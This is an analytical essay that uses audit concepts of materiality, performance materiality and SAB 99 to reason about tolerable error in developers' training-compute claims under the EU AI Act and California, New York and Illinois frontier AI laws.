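# Audit materiality and sampling as a model for tolerable error in AI training-compute claims

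## What do a financial audit and a training-compute threshold have in common?

A financial statement audit is an independent examination of a company's own accounts. A training-compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which the law places extra duties on the developer. Both depend on numbers that an interested party calculates for itself, and both leave someone else to decide how far to trust them. Auditors have established methods for deciding this, but AI regulators mostly do not. The question became pressing on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

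### Who reports, who checks, who relies

A company's managers prepare financial statements that show what it owns and owes, what it earned, and where its cash went. An outside auditor examines the statements and publishes an opinion on them. Current and prospective shareholders and lenders then use the statements to decide what to do with their money. *AS 1000* (2024) is the general standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It makes management responsible for the statements and the auditor responsible only for the opinion. The auditor must be independent, in fact and in the eyes of a reasonable investor who knows the circumstances, and should assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

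An auditor looks for misstatements, which are differences between what a company reports and what the reporting rules require. If a company books in December a sale that the rules assign to January, it has misstated its revenue, whether by mistake or on purpose. Only material misstatements, those that would probably change a reasonable user's decision, threaten the auditor's opinion.

Even for these, the auditor promises only "reasonable assurance", which *AU-C Section 200.06* (2019), part of the American standards for audits of entities that are not publicly listed, describes as high but not absolute, because an audit has inherent limitations. For example, a retailer may issue ten million invoices a year, and the auditor will read only a small selection. A bank has to estimate the value of loans that will go bad, and nobody knows that figure, so the auditor can only judge whether the estimate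 is defensible. People who commit fraud also hide it, so a test that catches a typing error will miss a forged contract if the forgery is good and two employees vouch for it.

*The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cites an estimate by an association of fraud examiners that organizations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year, or $4.7 trillion worldwide. The estimate includes theft as well as false accounts, so it is a poor guide to how often accounts are wrong, but it explains why auditing standards mention fraud alongside error.

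The auditor may therefore still approve accounts that are materially wrong. Auditors call this possibility audit risk, and the PCAOB standard requires them to reduce it to an "appropriately low level". An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence to do so must either decline to give an opinion or resign, so an audit is allowed to end without a conclusion about the accounts.

### Counting operations

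To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and, after each pass, adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. This takes a great deal of arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations that the applicable law counts towards the training of a model. It is a quantity, not a speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand such chips would take about eleven and a half days if they could run at full speed throughout.

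Lawmakers want to single out the most capable models, but capability is hard to define in a statute and harder to measure before the model exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) argue for using compute as a stand-in. Compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, so one threshold can cover both, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can also estimate it early, since they have to reserve the chips before a large run begins. The Commission concedes in the same passage that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

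Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers increasingly get extra capability after training, by letting a model reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. In his illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with more computation during use. He gives no measurements for these figures, but he is right that computation during use can replace some training. He still regards thresholds as useful for a first screening. His objection concerns whether the law measures the right thing, which audit methods can't settle. They can help check whether a developer has reported its training compute correctly, and that check is needed as long as laws use training compute.

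### The laws that turn on the count

Two training-compute thresholds matter under the EU AI Act. The lower one comes from the Commission's guidelines, which interpret the Act but do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, a model is probably a "general-purpose AI model" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act calls whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market its "provider". The provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

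The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. In the notification, the provider states the compute to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks for as long as the model is in use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The open-source exemptions no longer apply. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof and must meet these obligations in the meantime.

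These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request for information is by itself grounds for a fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

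Three American states set their threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts a run intending to pass that figure, must publish a short transparency report with each release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, summarise its risk assessments for the public, and report to the state on risks from its internal use of its models. The statute's penalties apply only to these large developers.

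New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely copy those in the other two laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that both states shorten the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. A Biden administration executive order also created a federal reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26, but that rule is no longer in force.

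| Law | Line | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, indicative | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, a presumption | as above | as above |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | became law 29 September 2025 | $1 million per violation |
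| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | civil penalties, which the attorney general seeks |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first such requirement in the United States, and Cooley (2026) sees it as a move from self-reported compliance to verification.

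This audit largely does not check compute claims, meaning developers' statements of how much compute a model took or that it stayed below a line. The auditor examines whether the developer carries out its own safety framework, including its "internal controls", a term that the Act uses but does not otherwise define, as DLA Piper (2026) observes. But a developer must have a framework and hire an auditor only after its own count puts it over 10^26. If it puts its largest model at 9.8 × 10^25, it does not have to hire one. California's legislators seem to have noticed the general problem, since SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to prefer definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

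### One problem, two kinds of loss

An AI regulator is in a similar position to an investor reading accounts. A developer counts its own operations, and an official who wants to check the count cannot examine everything. A large run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and the EU count also includes work outside the main run, such as generating some kinds of synthetic training data. Officials then act on the result, and so do other companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original developer reports 3 × 10^25 operations when the true figure is 2 × 10^25, the modifier will calculate its threshold as 10^25 instead of about 6.7 × 10^24, and may exceed the true threshold without knowing.

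A listed company must publish its profit however large or small the profit is, but developers often make compute claims only implicitly, by not reporting. A developer that believes it is under 10^25 does not notify the Commission, and California does not require transparency reports to include the compute figure. An auditor may therefore have no written claim to check in the cases that most need checking.

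The deeper difference lies in what an error costs. Suppose a company reports a profit of $105 million where the rules give $100 million, and investors value it at fifteen times profit. They overpay by 5%. Had the company reported $101 million they would have overpaid by 1%, and at $100.1 million hardly anyone would care. An investor's loss usually grows with the error, which is why it makes sense for an auditor to pick a size below which errors do not matter much. (Usually, because accounts have switches of their own: a loan agreement may let the bank call in its money if profit falls below a set figure.)

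Suppose a model's true training compute is 1.02 × 10^25 and its developer puts it at 9.9 × 10^24. This error of about 3% removes the duty to notify and, with it, the duties to evaluate the model and manage its systemic risks. If another developer puts a run of 5 × 10^26 at 4 × 10^26, the error is 20%, but no duty changes under EU or California law. One can tell almost nothing about an error's legal effect from its size without also knowing how far the true figure is from the threshold.

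Some of these thresholds are more rigid than others. The Commission treats 10^23 as only an indication, so a model that only transcribes speech is outside the category even at 10^24. At 10^25 a provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission will consider how far above the threshold the model is. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In California the number is part of the definition, and the statute doesn't provide for rebuttal. Danger doesn't jump at any of these thresholds. A model at 1.02 × 10^25 is practically the same as one at 9.9 × 10^24, so a small miscount there may do little harm to safety while completely changing how the law treats the developer. Whoever writes a rule on tolerable error has to choose whether to base it on the effect on safety or the effect on legal treatment.

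In Europe, the developers of the largest models are too far above the compute threshold for any plausible miscount to put them below it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the largest model of 2023 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and growth at four to five times a year. A crude extrapolation puts the largest run of 2026 between 3 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if that is ten times too high, the run would still be some thirty times over the EU threshold.

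The same paper counted about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Its data also allow a rough estimate of how many models fall close to the 10^25 threshold. The total compute used to train models of a given size has risen roughly in proportion to size, which implies that each factor-of-ten band contains about as many models as the next. If so, a little over a quarter of the models in the band around 10^25 fall within 30% of the threshold, which is the error that the Commission's guidelines allow in an estimate. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year in the top band. If the band around 10^25 gets as many, about four models a year will be too close to the threshold to classify reliably. This figure is rough and probably low, because their database omits many smaller models, though some of the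 four would never reach the EU market.

We can only infer who trains the models near the threshold. The most likely candidates are companies a generation or two behind the leaders, and large developers releasing the smaller models in their range. Firms that continue training an open model can also be near the one-third threshold for modifiers. The thresholds in the American states are closer to the frontier, so the developers near them are bigger, and some will already have crossed them with another model. A miscount changes less for such a company because it remains a frontier developer and must still keep a framework, although the framework no longer covers the miscounted model.

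## How do auditors decide how large an error may be?

The U.S. legal test of materiality comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a merger. National Industries owned 34% of TSC Industries, and its nominees held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The board proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National's securities, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts it thought shareholders needed, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

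The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this standard too low, because a company facing heavy damages for every omission would bury its shareholders in trivial information. For a shareholder vote like this one, it required "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". A shareholder who sues does not have to prove that the missing fact would have changed anyone's vote.

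The Court also judged an omitted fact against the "total mix" of information shareholders already had. TSC's statement had disclosed National's 34% holding, its five nominees and their jobs at National, so the Court would not call the chairmanship obviously important.

The Court was just as reluctant to set a numerical threshold for the test. A holder of TSC's common stock would have calculated from the prices printed in the statement that National was paying 22% above the market price. The premium was 14% when calculated using an investment bank's lower value for part of the payment and share prices from the day the companies fixed the terms. The Court left for trial whether the statement had misled shareholders about the premium and whether the difference was material.

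The PCAOB's *AS 2105* quotes the Court's test and then requires the auditor to turn it into a specified amount of money before planning the work. Many other countries use the international standard, ISA 320, which XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 320* (2026) reproduces. Under that text, a misstatement is material if it "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users". Weaver's *What Makes an Audit Issue "Material"?*, a 2019 note from an accounting firm, gives another wording from the body that writes American accounting rules, under which a misstatement is material if an effect on a reasonable person's judgment is "probable".

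"Could" seems to set a lower threshold than "would", though "reasonably be expected" raises it again. The difference probably matters more to lawyers than to auditors planning their work, because none of these wordings translates into a percentage.

ISA 320 lets the auditor assume that the readers whose decisions count know something about business, study the accounts with reasonable care, and understand that some figures are estimates. The auditor considers what these readers need as a group and ignores the special needs of any one of them. The XRB text adds that a public body's main readers are often legislators and regulators, so the law influences what is material.

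A compute claim is more like the public body's accounts than a listed company's, because its main reader is a regulator whose decision changes at a figure fixed in advance. A listed company has thousands of investors, and nobody knows at what profit each of them would sell.

### From a benchmark to an amount

Auditors usually start with a benchmark, a figure in the accounts that readers care about, and take a percentage of it. For a for-profit company, the benchmark is often profit before tax from continuing operations. If that profit is $100 million and the auditor applies 5%, materiality for the accounts as a whole is $5 million.

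The auditor has some freedom in choosing the benchmark. ISA 320 also lists revenue, gross profit, total expenses, equity and net assets, and tells the auditor to consider how the company is financed, where it is in its life cycle and how volatile the benchmark is. Percentages of revenue are normally lower than percentages of profit because revenue is the larger number, but the results can still differ. If the same company has revenue of $1.5 billion, 0.5% of revenue gives $7.5 million, which is 50% more than the profit-based figure.

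Profit works badly as a benchmark when it is close to zero. If the company earns only $2 million on its $1.5 billion of revenue, 5% of profit is $100,000, less than a hundredth of one percent of revenue, and an audit that precise would be extremely expensive. The auditor can then use revenue instead, or a "normalised" profit based on past years if something exceptional has happened. This makes the audit practicable but loosens the limit just when a modest error could turn a profit into a loss. A percentage limit would work badly for compute thresholds because it doesn't depend on how close the reported figure is to the threshold.

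European audit regulators have also criticised the choice of benchmark. A report from their committee, CEAOB (2022), urged auditors to pay more attention to the figures investors follow and to reconsider total assets as the benchmark for banks and insurers. A threshold based on assets can be large relative to profit. For example, a bank with $100 billion of assets might earn $1 billion before tax. At 0.5% of assets, materiality would be $500 million, or half the year's pre-tax profit.

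If smaller errors in a particular item would influence readers, the auditor must set a lower materiality level for that item than for the accounts as a whole. ISA 320 gives as examples directors' pay, transactions with related parties, and research spending at a drug company. One reason it gives for a lower level is that law or regulation affects what readers expect of the item. By analogy, an auditor could justify a much tighter limit for a legally decisive compute figure than for the rest of a developer's records.

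### Why each account gets a lower limit

An auditor who looked only for single errors of $5 million or more would miss four errors of $2 million each. Each is immaterial alone, but if they all inflate profit, the accounts are wrong by $8 million. The auditor will also miss some errors of any size. The XRB text defines "aggregation risk" as the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed materiality.

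Auditors reduce this risk by working to a lower amount, which the international standards call performance materiality. It is commonly 50% to 75% of materiality, or $2.5 million to $3.75 million in the example. The PCAOB standard instead requires auditors to set a "tolerable misstatement" for each account, also below materiality. In a group of companies, auditors must also set it for each location or business unit, because errors in different subsidiaries add up.

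A simple calculation shows how much the lower amount helps. Suppose the auditor tests k accounts separately, each with a limit of T, and that after testing there remains a one-in-twenty chance that the hidden error in any one account exceeds T in either direction. Suppose also that the hidden errors are independent, normally distributed and as likely to raise profit as to lower it. The standard deviation of each account's hidden error is then T/1.96, and the standard deviation of the total is √k times as large. The table gives the chance that the total exceeds materiality of $5 million.

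| Limit for each account | 2 accounts | 4 accounts | 10 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 17% | 33% | 54% |
| $3.75 million | 6% | 19% | 41% |
| $2.5 million | 0.6% | 5% | 22% |

If the auditor tests four accounts to the full $5 million each, there is a one-in-three chance that the accounts as a whole are materially wrong, even though each account has passed its own test at the one-in-twenty level. Halving the limit to $2.5 million per account brings the overall chance back to one in twenty. In general, the limit that keeps the overall chance at that level is M/√k, where M is materiality and k is the number of accounts. For ten accounts, the limit would be about $1.6 million, well below the common range.

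Errors in the same direction are worse because they don't partly cancel out. A company under pressure to show a profit may make this kind of error. To guarantee that four such errors total no more than $5 million, the auditor would have to limit the error in each account to $1.25 million.

The common range can still be adequate, because most accounts probably contain much less hidden error than their limits allow, and an auditor may check a few very large items completely. But choosing a figure of 50% or 75% requires a judgement about how many accounts are likely to be wrong and by how much. ISA 320 says that setting performance materiality is not "a simple mechanical calculation", and tells the auditor to consider what is known about the company and what errors were found in earlier audits. For a first-year audit, where the auditor has no such history, CEAOB favours a larger "haircut", or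 reduction from materiality.

In practice, auditors may set the limit less thoughtfully. Fieldguide, which publishes guidance for auditors, believes that most senior staff would name 75% if asked which figure they last used, and that many could not justify it by reference to risk. Fieldguide does not base this impression on a survey. The choice matters because a lower limit means larger samples and more work.

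A developer's compute total is also a sum of the compute used in the main training run and in any other work the law counts. If a checker allowed each part an error as large as the one allowed for the total, every part could pass while their combined error exceeded the total's limit.

### Small errors, changed figures and the final sum

Auditors may set an amount below which misstatements are "clearly trivial" and leave those out of their records. The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, its standard on evaluating audit results, distinguishes "clearly trivial" from "not material". A clearly trivial error must be of a smaller order of magnitude than materiality and must not matter even when added to other such errors. If there is any doubt, the auditor records the error. In the running example, the auditor might choose $250,000, a twentieth of materiality, but the standards give no percentage for this threshold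 either.

Auditors often set materiality from a forecast before the year ends, so they may have to revise it. If materiality is 5% of earnings and a company expected to earn $100 million but earns $70 million, materiality falls from $5 million to $3.5 million. Performance materiality, at 75% of that, falls from $3.75 million to about $2.6 million. The auditor then has to check whether tests designed for the higher figures were thorough enough, and extend them if they weren't.

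At the end, the auditor adds up the remaining errors. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), the British regulator's version of the international standard on this step, suggests sorting them into three types. "Factual" misstatements are beyond doubt. "Judgmental" misstatements arise when the auditor considers management's estimate or choice of accounting policy unreasonable. "Projected" misstatements are the auditor's best estimate of the error in a whole population, based on the errors in a sample.

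Suppose the auditor finds that the company booked a $1.2 million sale too early and set aside $0.9 million too little for customers who will not pay. The auditor also finds $60,000 of overstatement in a sample of the inventory, which projects to $1.8 million across the whole inventory. The errors total $3.9 million, and all three overstate profit.

This total is below the original $5 million, but it leaves only $1.1 million of room for errors that the tests missed. Under both standards, a total that approaches materiality is a reason to reconsider the audit plan, because the missed errors may well be larger than the remaining room. The auditor can do more testing or persuade management to correct the accounts. If management reverses the early sale, the total falls to $2.7 million.

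The FRC standard requires the auditor to reassess materiality before judging the uncorrected total. In this example, if profit comes in at $70 million and materiality falls to $3.5 million, the original $3.9 million is already over the limit.

If management refuses to correct an error, the auditor must find out why and take the reason into account. The PCAOB standard specifically mentions companies that correct errors when doing so raises profit but not when it would lower profit. This pattern is evidence of bias, even if each uncorrected error is small. The auditor must also consider whether an error was deliberate and whether its nature makes it material regardless of size.

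### Where 5% comes from, and what auditors actually choose

No auditing standard prescribes 5%. AS 2105 contains no percentages. ISA 320 mentions 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, but only as examples, and adds that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate. Neither standard derives a percentage from evidence about how investors respond to errors.

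The figure is best understood as a professional custom that arose because auditors had to set an amount for every audit and the standards did not tell them how. McKee and Eilifsen, in *Current Materiality Guidance for Auditors*, noted the lack of formal guidance on applying the standards' concept. Audit firms wrote their own guidance. Eilifsen and Messier (2015), in *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms*, studied the internal rules of eight of the largest American firms, which outsiders do not normally see. The resulting amounts were just as hard to see, and Brennan and Gray (2005) subtitled their literature review, *The Impact of Materiality*, "Accounting's Best Kept Secret".

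*Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) provides the best evidence of the materiality amounts auditors actually set. It draws on records of those amounts that the eight largest firms gave the PCAOB for its inspections, covering 2,150 companies and 4,284 annual audits inspected between 2005 and 2015. The most common amount was 5% of pre-tax income, but many auditors used a different benchmark, adjusted the benchmark, or applied a different percentage.

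Pre-tax income, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts auditors chose. This is weaker evidence of a formula than it seems, because companies differ enormously in size and any sensible method gives a large company a larger amount than a small one. Two auditors could still choose quite different amounts for the same company. The weights on the three measures also shifted with the company's circumstances, such as its financial performance, and Choudhary and colleagues conclude that auditors do more than apply a rule of thumb.

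They then tested whether the choice matters. For each audit they worked out a normal range of materiality and located the auditor's amount within it, calling an amount near the top "looser". Looser materiality went with fewer hours of work and lower fees, as one would expect if the auditor was looking only for larger errors. Auditors with looser materiality also proposed smaller corrections. Some of these smaller corrections seem to reflect missed errors rather than better accounts, because in the extreme cases looser materiality also went with more restatements, where a company later has to correct accounts it has already published.

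The study cannot prove that looser limits caused the restatements, since an auditor who sets a loose limit may also be careless in other ways. The PCAOB also picks audits for inspection partly because it expects to find problems in them. The researchers tested for this and found reassuring results, though they accept that their findings may not hold for all audits. Even so, the study gives reason for caution about letting a checker set the tolerance privately, because a looser tolerance makes the checker's work cheaper and the client may never learn that it was used.

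The 5% limit is flexible once someone has found an error. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson study correspondence in which the SEC questioned companies about errors in their accounts. In most of the cases, managers judged an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. They usually admitted this and argued that other considerations outweighed it. Because these cases attracted the SEC's attention, they are weak evidence about errors in general, and managers have an interest in avoiding a restatement. The cases do show that a company can find another benchmark against which its error looks small.

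Regulators also have the opposite worry, that auditors and their clients fixate on numerical thresholds and overlook the context of an error. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper address this concern in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*. Both complaints can be true, since a company can cite the threshold when its error is below 5% and appeal to context when it is above.

One remedy is for auditors to disclose the materiality they used. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) report that the United Kingdom and the Netherlands require this, while the PCAOB and the international standard-setter decided against such a rule. British and Irish audit reports from 2013 to 2020 closely resemble the American inspection data. For nearly three in four companies, auditors started from pre-tax profit, sometimes adjusted, and the most common percentage was 5%, though many auditors used a different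 one. Disclosure therefore does not seem to have produced a single rule, but it lets readers see how large an error the auditor was prepared to accept.

### When an estimate is less certain than the limit

All of this assumes that there is a correct figure to compare with the reported one, but for some items no correct figure can be determined to within the auditor's limit. Christensen, Glover and Wood argued in 2012 that some estimates in company accounts carry uncertainty many times larger than materiality. They were especially concerned with fair values, which are estimates of what an asset would sell for, and doubted that an audit could give the usual level of assurance about such figures.

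The problem is common when the auditor bases materiality on profit but the estimate concerns a much larger pool of assets. A lender with $10 billion of loans might earn $100 million before tax, so materiality at 5% of profit is $5 million. If the evidence supports expected losses between 1.8% and 2.2% of the loans, the reasonable range runs from $180 million to $220 million. That range is $40 million wide, eight times materiality, and further checking may not narrow it because the losses depend on what happens to the economy.

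Under the PCAOB standard, auditors test whether an estimate is reasonable. If the recorded figure lies within the range that the evidence supports, there is ordinarily no misstatement. If it lies outside, the misstatement is the difference between the figure and the nearest end of the range.

This rule can allow large departures from the best estimate. If the lender's best-supported estimate is $200 million and it records $182 million, its profit is $18 million higher than it would be under the best estimate. That difference is more than three times materiality, yet the auditor would ordinarily record no error. If the lender records $177 million, the figure is $23 million from the best estimate, but the misstatement is only $3 million, which is below materiality.

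Auditors can examine the method and data behind an estimate, and they can look for bias across several estimates. The PCAOB standard requires the auditor to consider whether management is biasing the accounts if each estimate is reasonable by itself but all of them raise profit, or if estimates sit at one end of the range in one year and at the other end in the next. ISA 320 also suggests that disclosures of how sensitive an uncertain fair value is to its assumptions may need a lower materiality level than the rest of the accounts. Such disclosures let readers judge the uncertainty for themselves.

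The range rule would work badly near a compute threshold. If the evidence supports any figure from 8 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer's claim of 9 × 10^24 is reasonable under the accounting rule and the auditor has no misstatement to report, but half of the range lies above the 10^25 threshold.

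## When does a very small error count as material?

A limit set as a percentage of profit can also fail when everybody agrees on the correct figure. Suppose a company earned 50 cents a share but reports 52, and analysts had forecast 51. The error is 4%, below the customary 5% limit, but it makes the company appear to beat a forecast it missed. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99), issued by SEC staff in 1999, covers errors of this kind and explains why a percentage cannot be the only test of materiality.

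### Why the SEC staff wrote SAB 99

Some companies had come to treat the 5% custom as an allowance. The SEC's press release for the bulletin, *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing the Concept of Materiality* (1999), describes the growing use of "immaterial" adjustments to manage reported earnings. For example, a company that promised a $100 million profit but earned $98 million could book $2 million of January's profit in December, then tell its auditor that a 2% error was too small to correct. In a 1998 speech, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt had asked why companies worked so hard to create these errors if the errors did not matter.

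SAB 99 begins with a company whose errors add up to 4% of net income. No single item is wrong by more than 5%, so management and the auditor conclude that the accounts are acceptable. The SEC staff disagree, because relying only on 5%, or on any other number, "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They accept that 5% can support a preliminary assumption that a smaller error is unlikely to matter, but the company and its auditor must then look at the circumstances, because an error below 5% can still be material.

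A staff bulletin is not a rule, and this one did not carry the Commission's official approval, but the Commission soon relied on it in court and a federal appeals court cited it with approval. Lynn Turner, then the SEC's chief accountant, said the bulletin did not "break any new ground", since it applied the Supreme Court's existing test of what a reasonable investor would consider important.

### Errors that cross a line

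The SEC staff list nine circumstances that may make a small error material. In six of them, the error can move a figure past a line. It may:

- hide a change in earnings or another trend;
- hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts;
- turn a loss into a profit, or the reverse;
- affect compliance with a regulatory requirement;
- affect compliance with a loan agreement or another contract;
- raise managers' pay, for example by meeting the condition for a bonus.

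The other three are whether the item can be measured precisely, whether it concerns an important part of the business, and whether the error hides an unlawful transaction.

A company with revenue of $1.5 billion that loses $400,000 but reports a profit of $600,000 has misstated its result by $1 million, or less than 0.07% of revenue. An auditor who relied only on a materiality threshold of 0.5% of revenue, or $7.5 million, would ignore this error even though it changed a loss into a profit. In the 1970s, well before SAB 99, the SEC was teaching at least some of its young lawyers that the dollar that takes a company from profit to loss is material.

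A small error can also be material if it hides a breach of a regulatory requirement. If an insurer must hold $500 million of capital and reports $502 million, a $3 million overstatement hides a breach, although it is only 0.6% of the reported figure. SAB 99 is written for investors, who care about the breach because the regulator may fine the insurer or restrict its business. The regulator mainly wants to know whether the insurer has met the requirement.

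A loan covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, and it often requires the borrower to keep a financial ratio above a set level. Suppose a company owes $100 million within the next year and must hold at least twice that amount in current assets, such as cash and inventory. It reports current assets of $201 million, a ratio of 2.01, so it appears to comply. If it has overstated its inventory by $2 million, about 1% of current assets, its true ratio is 1.99 and it is in default.

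In a footnote to SAB 99, the SEC staff point out that an inventory adjustment too small to matter to profit may still be material because it puts the company in default on its loans. If the company's profit is $100 million and materiality is $5 million, an auditor who considered only the effect on profit might leave such an error uncorrected.

An error slightly more than half that size would be enough. The company needs $200 million of current assets and reports $201 million, so any overstatement above $1 million hides a breach. The table shows how this $1 million threshold changes with the reported ratio when current liabilities stay at $100 million.

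| Reported ratio | Largest overstatement of current assets that leaves the company in compliance | Share of reported current assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | $1 million | 0.5% |
| 2.05 | $5 million | 2.4% |
| 2.10 | $10 million | 4.8% |
| 2.50 | $50 million | 20% |

When a reported figure is close to a threshold, the limit on error is the distance between them. Farther away, ordinary materiality applies because it is the smaller amount. In this example, the limit is the distance to the covenant threshold when the reported ratio is below 2.05, and the usual $5 million above that. This formula is not in SAB 99, but it follows from treating a hidden covenant breach as material.

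The direction of the error also matters. Although understating current assets cannot hide a breach here, understating current liabilities by just over $500,000 can, because the company must hold two dollars of current assets for every dollar of current liabilities.

The distance shows which errors change the outcome, but an error is material only if readers also care about that outcome. Breaking a covenant on a small overdraft may matter little to a company with $1.5 billion of revenue. Even on larger loans, lenders rarely demand immediate repayment after a breach. More than a quarter of listed American companies breach a financial covenant at some point, and many of them are not in financial distress. But companies tend to borrow much less after a breach, so it usually has some effect even if the lender does not demand immediate repayment.

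The rule also becomes impossible to audit as the distance shrinks. If the company reports a ratio of exactly 2.00, any overstatement hides a breach, and no affordable audit can rule out every error. An auditor can set a smaller limit for the items in the ratio and test them more thoroughly, but cannot reduce it to zero. The distance rule is therefore easier to use for judging an error already found than for planning an audit.

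The SEC staff also quote an accounting principle that larger errors may be immaterial when an item is hard to measure precisely. For instance, an error in the bills a company owes may matter more than an equally large error in its estimate of what a lawsuit will cost. This principle conflicts with the distance rule when an uncertain estimate is near a threshold, because the distance rule calls for less tolerance there. SAB 99 doesn't rank its nine circumstances, so if such an estimate decides whether a company meets a covenant, the auditor has to choose between the principle and the rule.

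A company may also face several thresholds at once. It might overstate revenue and expenses by the same amount. Its profit would still be correct, but the overstated revenue could meet a minimum set by a contract. Under the bulletin, companies should judge each error separately before adding the errors up, and a material overstatement of revenue remains material even if an equal overstatement of expenses cancels its effect on profit.

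### Small errors made on purpose

A manager's intention does not by itself make a misstatement material under SAB 99, but it can be strong evidence of materiality. If a finance director moves $2 million of profit from January to December to reach a target, he presumably expects investors to care whether the company reached it. The SEC staff therefore tell companies and auditors not to assume that small intentional misstatements are immaterial.

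They also explain that if such errors were acceptable, management could adjust any profit figure within the allowed margin. With a 5% allowance, a company that earned $100 million could report anything from $95 million to $105 million, and investors could not tell which figures were honest. Auditors tolerate small errors because finding all of them would cost too much, but this reason does not apply to an error that management created and could simply reverse.

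A deliberate misstatement can be illegal even if it is immaterial. American securities law requires listed companies to keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning detailed enough to satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. SEC staff consider how significant the error is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct, and how clear the accounting rules are. A software fault that misposts a few invoices generally won't break this law, but a similar error probably will if senior managers create it to manage earnings. Anyone who knowingly falsifies the records may face criminal charges.

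Unless an illegal act is clearly inconsequential, an auditor who discovers it must tell management and make sure that the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit, knows about it, whether or not the act has a material effect on the accounts. The auditor may also have to reassess the risk of the audit, change the tests, and consider resigning.

Deliberate and accidental errors of the same size therefore call for different responses. A deliberate error also gives the auditor reason to doubt the other figures, because a manager who has falsified one entry may have falsified more.

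### Objections, and what happens in practice

Critics complained that SAB 99 replaced a usable number with a vague standard that exposed managers to liability for honest mistakes of judgement. Its list of nine circumstances is also explicitly incomplete, so a company can check them all and still be wrong about whether an error is material. This makes the outcome less predictable, but a closed list would give companies new limits to work around, as some had done with the 5% custom.

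Another worry is hindsight, because an error will look material if the company's share price falls sharply after it reveals the error, even if nobody could have predicted the fall. The SEC staff say that the market's reaction alone is too blunt a test, though a company must take into account a reaction that it expects. The worry is weaker when an error moves a result across a threshold, such as a covenant ratio, a bonus target or last year's profit, because the threshold is known before the auditor judges the error. It is stronger when the auditor must decide whether investors consider a particular division important.

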